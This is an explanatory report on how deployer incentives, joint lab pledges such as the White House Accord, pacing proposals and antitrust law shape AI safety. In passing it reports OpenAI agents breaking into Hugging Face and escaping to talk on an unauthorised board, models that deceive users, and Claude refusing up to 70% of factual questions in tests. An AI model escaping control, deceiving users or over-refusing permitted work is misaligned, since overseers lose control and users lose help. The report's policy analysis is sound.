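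Each agency's target for *N* depends on the price of data and on how much its profit would rise if its costs fell. If the target is 100 units and the lab's data is worth 40, the agency adds 60. If the lab's contribution rises to 50, the agency adds 50. The lab's extra work saves the agencies money, but it makes the chatbots safer only once the lab's total contribution exceeds 100 units.

The agencies' target is higher than the one that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others, which is a gain for that agency but not for the industry as a whole. With five agencies, β = 1 and moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each agency's target is about 53% above the level that maximises industry profit.

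In the same example, the target is still about 3% below the level that would maximise industry profit and customers' benefits combined, so the chatbots aren't too safe for the public. Even this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

The lab's safety work makes the model more valuable to the agencies, but the lab gets only part of that value back in fees. If ρ is 0.5 and the lab has the same bargaining power as each agency, a lab that charges a flat subscription collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize industry profit, provided the agencies still add some data of their own. If it charges by the token (a small unit of text), the share falls to about 18%, because agencies then save money by using the model less.

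The agencies would be better off if they all paid the lab to do more safety training. But each negotiates alone, and only after the lab has invested, so none can buy a safer model by offering a higher fee. They could solve this by jointly paying for the training in advance. A government subsidy to the lab might also work.

Tsoy's results apply to ordinary errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, not to catastrophes. This is a serious limit for frontier AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the agencies, and no agency would gain customers by preventing it. The main model also has only one lab, so a dissatisfied agency can do without AI but can't switch to a competitor. Only the deployers bear the losses from accidents in this model, though Tsoy finds that making the lab liable leads to similar results.

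### How a weak rule can make products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a lab that builds a general model and a deployer that adapts it. Both can make the model safer, and they agree on how to split the revenue before either starts work.

Suppose they split it equally, and each unit of safety in the finished product brings in $2 million. The cost of adding safety rises steeply, from $0.25 million for half a unit to $1 million for one unit and $4 million for two. These figures are invented, but the structure follows the simplest version of the model.

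| Rule | Lab adds | Deployer adds | Safety of product | Lab's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.75m | $0.75m |
| Product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $0.90m | $0.09m |
| Model must reach 1 and product 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | $1.00m | $1.00m |

A rule requiring a safety level of 0.9, which the product already exceeded, makes the product less safe and the lab richer. The lab can stop investing in safety because the deployer must then reach 0.9 by itself, and still makes a small profit by doing so.

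The rule in the last row works better because it sets a minimum for each company. Without a rule, each company pays for its own safety work but receives only half the revenue that work brings in, so both do too little. Both earn more when the law makes them do more. Laufer and colleagues also simulated a lab with three deployers, whose products varied in performance as well as safety. A rule that applied only to the deployers made two of the three products less safe.

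Such backfiring doesn't occur in Tsoy's model, a difference Tsoy attributes to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, bargaining and competition. The timing of payment probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the lab negotiates its fee after investing, so a lab that neglects safety gets less money. Under a revenue share fixed in advance, like the one between OpenAI and Microsoft, a lab can cut its safety work and keep the same percentage.

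The same reasoning applies to a deployer's own promises. A bank that guarantees its customers a safe chatbot, no matter how poor the underlying model is, may be telling the lab that the lab can leave the safety work to the bank. The bank would do better to set a minimum standard for the model as well.

### Which levers give deployers a vote?

A deployer can write that standard into its contract. It might also ask for notice before the lab changes a model, prompt reports of accidents and the right to cancel if the model fails an agreed test. A contract could go further and forbid the lab to release a model without the customer's approval, but a lab with thousands of customers couldn't give them all a veto. The Deployment Safety Board was possible partly because OpenAI had one dominant partner.

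Deployers can also test a model before they buy it and add protections afterwards, without anyone's permission. Before the public launch of Bing's chatbot, Microsoft had experts attack it to find weaknesses. It then released the product gradually and limited the length of conversations. It also switched on its own content filter by default for Meta's Llama 2. But if a model fails a test, the deployer can only keep it out of its own products, while the lab can still sell it to others and use it internally. Similarly, an insurer that won't cover a model gives deployers a reason to stop using it but no say in the lab's decisions.

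A few deployers get early access to models that are closed to the public. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing consortium use its Mythos model to search critical infrastructure for security flaws. According to aicentral, members share sensitive technical information and get exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has described as far more capable than any public model. They can warn Anthropic about faults before a wider release, but access alone gives them no vote on whether that release goes ahead.

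Glasswing's members are also less able than ordinary customers to threaten to leave, because they would lose a model they can't buy elsewhere. If they were given a vote, they might use it to protect their advantage, because a member with exclusive use of a powerful model has a commercial reason to oppose its general release, even if the model is safe.

### Do customers gain influence when returns fall?

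A lab that is losing revenue has more reason to listen to a customer who threatens to leave, and the threat is more believable when the customer has alternatives. Microsoft, for example, has been developing its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*), so it can increasingly replace OpenAI's.

But customers may use this influence to get lower prices. If a bank wins a 20% discount by threatening to switch, the lab has less money for safety work. Customers might also push the lab to remove safeguards that interrupt their work.

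Deployers would also have less reason to pay for safety themselves. In the travel example, an agency with fewer sales saves less by preventing accidents. If the market halves, the agency's target falls from 100 units of safety data to about 71. The lab still contributes 40, because the value of its data to the agencies depends on what they would have paid to collect it themselves, not on their sales. Each agency therefore cuts its own contribution from 60 units to 31.

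A deployer close to bankruptcy might choose a cheaper, less tested model even if a financially sound one wouldn't. Suppose the cheaper model saves $1 million a year but adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident costing $50 million. A deployer with plenty of money would refuse, because the added expected loss of $2.5 million a year is more than the saving. A deployer worth only $10 million can't lose more than that, so its added expected loss is $0.5 million, which is less than the saving. The people harmed in the accident would bear the rest of the cost.

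A deployer could protect its safety standards by signing a contract with the lab in good times that keeps them in force through a slump. In return, the lab would most likely want a promise to keep buying. The deployer would then have a firmer say over the model but less freedom to leave, which it might regret if a rival lab later offered something safer.

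## What have rival labs agreed to do together?

A customer that wants more testing can ask only the labs it buys from, and a lab that agrees has to pay for tests its rivals may skip. Labs can avoid that disadvantage by all accepting the same rule. Since 2023 they have jointly promised to warn each other of dangers, publish safety policies and hire outside auditors. They haven't agreed on how fast to develop AI or how much to spend on making it safe.

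### The first agreements

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum's main tasks are to identify good safety practices, advance safety research and help companies, governments and academics share information, according to Longterm Wiki. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was still the only major frontier lab outside the forum in July 2026, as TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported.

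In March 2025 the forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them and new capabilities that could threaten public safety. If one lab learns of a trick that gets its model to explain how to make a weapon, it can warn the others before someone tries it on their models. A lab gives up little by sharing this kind of warning, which doesn't help a rival win customers. A warning about a new capability is more sensitive, because rivals also learn how far the lab has got. Each member decides what to report, and the others may never find out if it withholds something.

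The forum has also led to a small amount of joint spending on safety. In October 2023, its founders and several philanthropists created a fund of just over $10 million for outside research. Anthropic alone takes in that much in less than an hour and a half at its sales rate for the third quarter of 2026.

A broader agreement followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, made the same promises to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a safety policy by February 2025 that defined what level of risk was intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

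This is the labs' only joint promise that commits them to stop. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it, so two companies could both keep the promise and stop at very different levels of danger. A company can also rewrite the policy that contains the threshold, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

A company that falls short of its Seoul commitments risks only criticism. xAI had published just a draft policy by the deadline. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling the commitments, and it kept the model on sale.

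In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 generally behaved well. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes.

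A rival is a good tester in some ways, because it has the skill to find faults and no reason to overlook them. But the results came too late to affect these models' release, and neither lab had promised to act on them or to repeat the exercise. Each lab also controlled the other's access to its models. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, although it said it would still allow safety testing.

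### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's official term for AI. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Unlike the forum, the Accord includes Musk's lab but not Microsoft or Amazon.

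Zuckerberg began thinking about such a pact at a state dinner the week before, as Gold reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). He then drafted it, according to reports cited in Stan's *‘This is a start’* (2026).

The Accord commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. The September text had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the six companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

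| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
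| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without permission. But the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). OpenAI may be able to meet the deadline for hiring auditors with the four outside assessors it signed agreements with in November.

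The companies make most of the important decisions themselves. They can choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*. Business Standard reported that the Accord also sets no common testing method. One lab's auditor could therefore spend six months studying its training systems while another's spends two weeks reading its policies, and both labs would have passed an audit.

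A lab that refuses to cooperate faces no penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) found no enforcement mechanism in it. A company that missed a deadline might embarrass itself in front of a government that can regulate it, but that is much weaker pressure than a fine. The new dates make the first failures easier to see, because outsiders can check in January whether each company has named an auditor.

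The Accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. It also sets no minimum safety budget, so a lab short of cash could cut its internal team from 50 people to five and still have an internal team.

The newest joint pledge requires even less of the companies. On 4 December, King Charles III launched the ten Dumfries House Principles for AI, which several labs had helped to draft. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none of them has formally signed. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), one principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for harms they could have foreseen. The companies don't have to report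 what they do to follow it.

### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Accord's signatories are planning an organisation that could give auditors a common standard. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal in July 2026. About a month earlier, the US government had shut down the model Fable 5, showing that it could switch off a leading model overnight.

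Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members, and it works under government oversight. His version for AI would test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

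At first, labs would voluntarily hand over their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could sell it in the United States. The rule would apply to models from any country, TechCentral reported, though Hassabis didn't explain how an American body would get Chinese labs to submit theirs. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

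The labs would pay for most of the standards body's work. Hassabis argued that it would need a lot of money to attract expert staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI welcomed the plan. In June, Amodei had called for something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

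Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei's September essay on pacing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By 24 September, they planned to set it up without government oversight, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a federal role, but the White House never issued the executive order it had drafted. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft lacked support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a fuller account of the same report, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government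 got further involved.

The Standards Authority was still a plan in early December 2026. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on it with Anthropic and Google, and the three hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Neither the companies nor any major news organisation appears to have announced or reported a launch.

李 describes four planned tasks for the Authority: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting accidents, spelling out how labs should carry out their earlier promises, and certifying auditors. Certifying auditors would fill an obvious gap in the Accord if labs then had to choose a certified one.

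The founders hadn't decided whether the Authority would also test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some planners doubted it had enough resources. The founders were also still discussing who would lead the Authority. Beth Barnes, the head of the evaluator METR, was a possible scientific adviser. She knows the subject well, but the Authority would need to keep her out of any decision about certifying METR.

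It is also unclear what the Authority could do to a lab that refused a test. In Hassabis's plan, such a lab would eventually lose access to the American market. FINRA's power over brokers rests on federal law, but a purely private body would have only the powers its members gave it by contract. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, so a member that disliked a ruling could point to competitors that faced none.

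A slump could also make the Authority harder to fund. Suppose three labs each contribute $100 million a year and one leaves to save money. The Authority would then have to cut its work by a third or ask the other two for $150 million each, which would give them more reason to leave. The founders could reduce this risk by paying several years' contributions in advance.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

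Even a compulsory 30-day review before release wouldn't limit how fast a lab builds new models, because the lab could use a model for its own research while the reviewers tested it. Amodei addressed the speed of development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he gave two reasons for acting then. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and safety research wasn't keeping up. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents escaped, and hundreds of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board.

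Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators such as METR would work inside each lab with access like an employee's. They would check that the lab followed its safety rules and report incidents as they happened.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on development.
3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on worldwide limits and inspect each other's compliance.

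Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The largest banks already have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors working from offices inside them. But unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, a lab that invites evaluators in can normally end the arrangement.

In the second step, labs would make their first real agreement on speed. They might set capability checkpoints. For example, once a model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, the lab would have to pass specified safety tests before developing it further. Labs might instead limit how much computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI. Inspectors could probably check computing power most easily, because large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity. A limit on AI improving AI would be much harder to check, because engineers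 also use AI for ordinary programming.

Whoever sets the safety tests at checkpoints also decides how much the labs slow down. A lab might spend a week at a checkpoint if the tests are easy, or years if nobody knows how to pass them. The labs would want a say in that decision, but the slowest and fastest labs would want different things.

Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the essay, and employees at several labs had already asked the US government in July to back tools for pacing. Altman told the UN Security Council later in September that OpenAI would slow down. Their support didn't commit the companies to a common limit. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government help, possibly including an exemption from competition law.

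### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had worked out a more detailed scheme three years earlier, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Labs test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A lab whose model fails the tests pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other labs learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The labs study the danger and put safeguards in place.
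5. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step makes this different from a checkpoint. Suppose Lab A is four months ahead of Lab B and, on 1 January, finds a dangerous capability that takes two months to make safe. If only A has to stop, its lead shrinks to two months by 1 March. A regains its full lead only if B obeys the rule and also stops when it reaches the same checkpoint, from 1 May to 1 July. If both labs stop from 1 January to 1 March, A stays four months ahead the whole time, so it loses less by being honest about what it found.

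The drawback is that B has to stop even though its own model can't yet do anything dangerous. B might accept this if it expected A to stop for B's future discoveries, but a lab that is always behind would rarely benefit in that way.

Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of their scheme, each with a different party deciding on a pause and different consequences for a lab that refuses.

| Version | Who decides | What a lab that refuses might face |
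|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab | Public criticism |
| Agreement between labs | The labs, under rules they wrote together | A claim for breach of contract |
| Shared auditor | One auditor that tests every lab's models | A claim for breach of its contract with the auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Legal penalties |

A shared auditor has advantages over an agreement that labs run themselves. If it finds a reason for concern at one lab, it can tell the others to pause without revealing all of that lab's secrets. It also removes a conflict of interest, because a lab that has to stop when its model fails a test has a reason to choose an easy test. But the labs would still pay the auditor, and they might not renew its contract if it stopped them too often.

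The closest real case to a joint pause is OpenAI's 11-day halt in September 2026, but no other lab had to stop with it. A slump might make such pauses easier or harder. Pausing research leaves existing models on sale, so a lab with steady customers would lose little revenue at first and might save money on computing. But a lab that needed a better model to win back customers might not survive a long pause.

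### Who supports joint rules, and who objects

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a start". According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it left companies enough freedom to innovate, including in safety. Altman argued more broadly for cooperation, saying that people become frightened when they suspect some in the industry may not do the right thing, and that coordination could give labs enough time to be careful.

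Huang signed the Accord but opposes slowing down together. At the September meeting that led to the Dumfries House Principles, he argued that each company is responsible for deploying its models safely, Freedom Bunker reported. Days later he said that if labs couldn't make their models safe, they would have to be shut down. He has also called public predictions of disaster "irresponsible".

The Accord is close to Huang's position, since it makes every company responsible for "its own technology". He has a point that a lab knows its own models best, and a common rule could lead every lab to make the same mistake. But a lab that shuts down a dangerous project alone may lose its customers to a rival that carries on, and Huang's argument doesn't solve that problem. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to labs, which would buy them more slowly if they agreed to pace development.

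David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, raised a different objection in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to benefit oneself at competitors' expense. He was writing before the Standards Authority was proposed, but the accusation applies more directly to it than to anything Anthropic had done by then, because three large labs would be writing standards that smaller ones might later have to meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel. Hassabis's original plan offered some protection through its independent majority and its seat for open-source developers, but it isn't clear how much of this the labs will keep.

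Other critics think voluntary agreements are too weak. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wants legal liability and regulation because the public suffers the consequences of the labs' unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to trusting labs so much to police themselves after the recent hacking incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules.

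These critics are right that none of the existing agreements can stop a lab that wants to go ahead. The argument for signing them anyway is that there were few alternatives. Duball reported that Congress was deadlocked over federal AI legislation in September 2026 and that Trump opposed it. A voluntary agreement does more harm than good only if it persuades lawmakers that they no longer need to act. The Accord's signatories tried to avoid this by acknowledging that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

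### Why testing is easier to agree on than speed

An audit costs every large lab a similar, fairly small amount and doesn't change which lab is ahead. A speed limit hurts some labs much more than others, because a lab that has promised investors rapid growth can't wait as easily as one with plenty of cash and a good product. The US government has also encouraged testing but not delay. Business Standard reported that Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he thinks the United States must stay ahead of China.

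An agreement to devote a share of resources to safety is also hard to check, because a lab could meet a target of, say, 10% of its computing by counting more of its ordinary research as safety work. An agreement to run particular tests is easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that a lab does enough other safety work.

Agreement on testing may also weaken when returns fall, even if no lab breaks it. The companies in the Accord have promised to meet regularly to update their standards, so in a slump they could decide together that a cheaper test was good enough. Since no company would be cheating, none would have a reason to retaliate. Only someone outside the group, such as a regulator or an independent majority on the Standards Authority's board, would have a reason to object.

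## Does competition law allow labs to agree on safety?

American competition (antitrust) law probably lets rival labs share accident reports and use the same safety tests. It may forbid them from agreeing to slow development, even if they want to prevent a catastrophe. No court appears to have decided a case about a safety agreement between AI labs, but four consumers filed such a case in September 2026.

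### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". It doesn't cover a company acting alone, so it didn't apply to OpenAI's 11-day halt in September 2026, which no rival had to join.

Carrying out a commitment that a lab made alone can require an agreement with a competitor. OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) points out that OpenAI could stop competing by itself but presumably couldn't assist a rival without the rival's consent. The two companies would then have an agreement, which might be illegal.

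Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se* (in themselves), so companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as cheaper or better products.

Public safety may not count as a benefit that can justify an agreement between competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A lab that defended a joint slowdown by saying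 that racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. It might do better to argue that customers want safer models and that the agreement gives them a better product, but this leaves out people who aren't customers and would suffer in a catastrophe.

### How the law might treat four safety agreements

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Rule of reason | Including prices or release dates |
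| Common safety tests | Rule of reason | Designing tests that shut out smaller rivals |
| Minimum safety budget | Probably rule of reason | Limiting what labs spend on better products |
| Joint slowdown | Possibly illegal per se | Having no shared safety project behind it |

Incident reports are the easiest case. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that sharing accidents and near misses would help labs avoid repeating each other's mistakes. A report that explains how a model escaped from a test does this without weakening competition. But if the lab adds that it will launch in March instead of January, its rivals learn that they can delay too.

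Common tests can reveal dangers that a single lab would miss, but labs can also use them to shut out competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust liability. Large labs could similarly agree on tests that smaller competitors can't afford. A $50 million test would cost 0.1% of revenue for a lab with $50 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $500 million.

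A minimum safety budget is harder to classify. Suppose labs agree to use at least 10% of their computing for safety. A lab that wants 100 units of computing for other work can still get them by buying about 111 in total, so the rule raises its costs without capping its output. An agreement to use no more than 90 units for capability research would be a cap. The labs would also need to check each other's budgets, which are commercially sensitive. An independent auditor could check them instead and report only whether each lab had met the minimum.

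A joint slowdown is the agreement that carries the most legal risk. Holland & Knight warn that if a court saw it as a plain restriction on output, a safety justification would probably not save it. They think a court would take a very different view of an agreement to invest together in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. But that agreement would leave out the joint slowdown, which is what supporters of pacing most want.

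The labs could argue that delaying a new model doesn't reduce a lab's output in the ordinary sense, because the lab can keep selling as much of its old one. They could also point out that courts usually reserve per se treatment for conduct they know well, and have never dealt with an agreement to pace AI. These arguments might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but the labs would still face the engineers' case. Letting a shared auditor order the pauses wouldn't remove the problem if the labs had agreed with each other to obey it.

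### Which protections already exist?

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects. A plaintiff who wins may also be limited to actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead thinks well-designed safety projects, including joint testing, could qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a joint slowdown. He proposes that Congress allow such restrictions if they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

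The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The exemption might cover a warning about a hacking technique but is less likely to cover research on why a model deceives its users. Felstead would either extend that law to AI or write a similar one.

Labs also used to have official guidance. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20% of a market and for research projects with at least three independent rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together would probably have been too big for the first zone but might have qualified for the second. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se.

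The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, which gives Felstead some hope of a new version. He was still calling for one in March 2026. Competition experts were still asking for guidance on AI in November, so labs probably have no replacement to rely on.

A lab can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but Just Security notes that such reviews often take months, which is too slow when the danger is urgent. Its example is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. American labs want to stop foreign rivals from distilling their models, but according to Just Security, fear of antitrust law has discouraged a joint response.

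The mere fear of competition regulators may already have limited safety work. Felstead suggests that it may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models when they evaluated each other's work in 2025. Neither company has confirmed this, and both had an obvious commercial reason to keep unreleased models secret.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this makes a subscription worth less. They want three times their losses and an order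 to end the alleged agreement.

According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They claim that the companies made their agreement entirely in the open. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and the same-day support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

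This evidence may not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need more than similar behaviour by competitors, who can independently reach the same decision. Executives who praise an essay haven't necessarily agreed to anything, and none of them named a shared limit on computing power or a date before which they wouldn't release a model. The plaintiffs' better evidence is that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and the content of those talks will matter more than what the companies published.

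The plaintiffs would also have to show what a slowdown cost them. If a jury decided that slower progress had made each of 50 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less for six months, the damages would be $600 million, or $1.8 billion after tripling. Antitrust law can make any one defendant pay the whole sum. But the value of a model that nobody has released is hard to estimate.

The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, Fortune reported in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects competitors who lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The labs can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow them all down, but they may not be allowed to agree among themselves to slow down before Congress acts.

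The known rulings so far have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and use arbitration instead, and the plaintiffs opposed this (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). We can't infer from that decision whether the judge thinks the companies made an illegal agreement.

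### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would exempt some safety cooperation between labs from competition law. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. Its main purpose is to let companies warn each other about threats such as theft, distillation and the use of models as weapons. According to Asianet Newsable, it also covers loss of control over AI systems.

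The sponsors would also let labs coordinate on "delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk AI models" if the labs first notify the government in writing, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). This would legalise a narrow kind of joint pause. But the wording covers deployment, so it might not protect an agreement to delay training.

Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal. Companies would have to prove that they qualified for the exemption, as the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) explains. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop companies from abusing the exemption, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

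Supporters tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. Senators had secured a place for it earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the bill at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and it isn't clear whether the exemption will survive. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

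### Do labs need a waiver at all?

In 2024 Anthropic told a US government agency that regulators should explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allowed. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei went further, asking for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He said the government wouldn't have to take part in those conversations, though it would be helpful for it to mediate them.

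OpenAI seems to disagree. Altman said two days after the essay that his company wouldn't wait for an exemption, and Lehane said its current talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need one. But both companies could be right, because they may be talking about different things. Lehane was defending discussions that reportedly concerned safety cooperation rather than a broad slowdown, while Amodei also wanted to agree on limits to development.

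The plaintiffs in *Buist* argue that Amodei's request shows he knew coordination might be illegal, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a careful lab will have less reason to ask in public whether a safety agreement is lawful.

A promise by the Justice Department not to sue wouldn't protect the labs from lawsuits by consumers, who don't need the government's permission to sue. The Defense Production Act offers one way around this, because it can give companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The president would first have to determine that there is a threat to national defence, so the Act would suit an agreement about AI-made weapons better than one about ordinary accidents.

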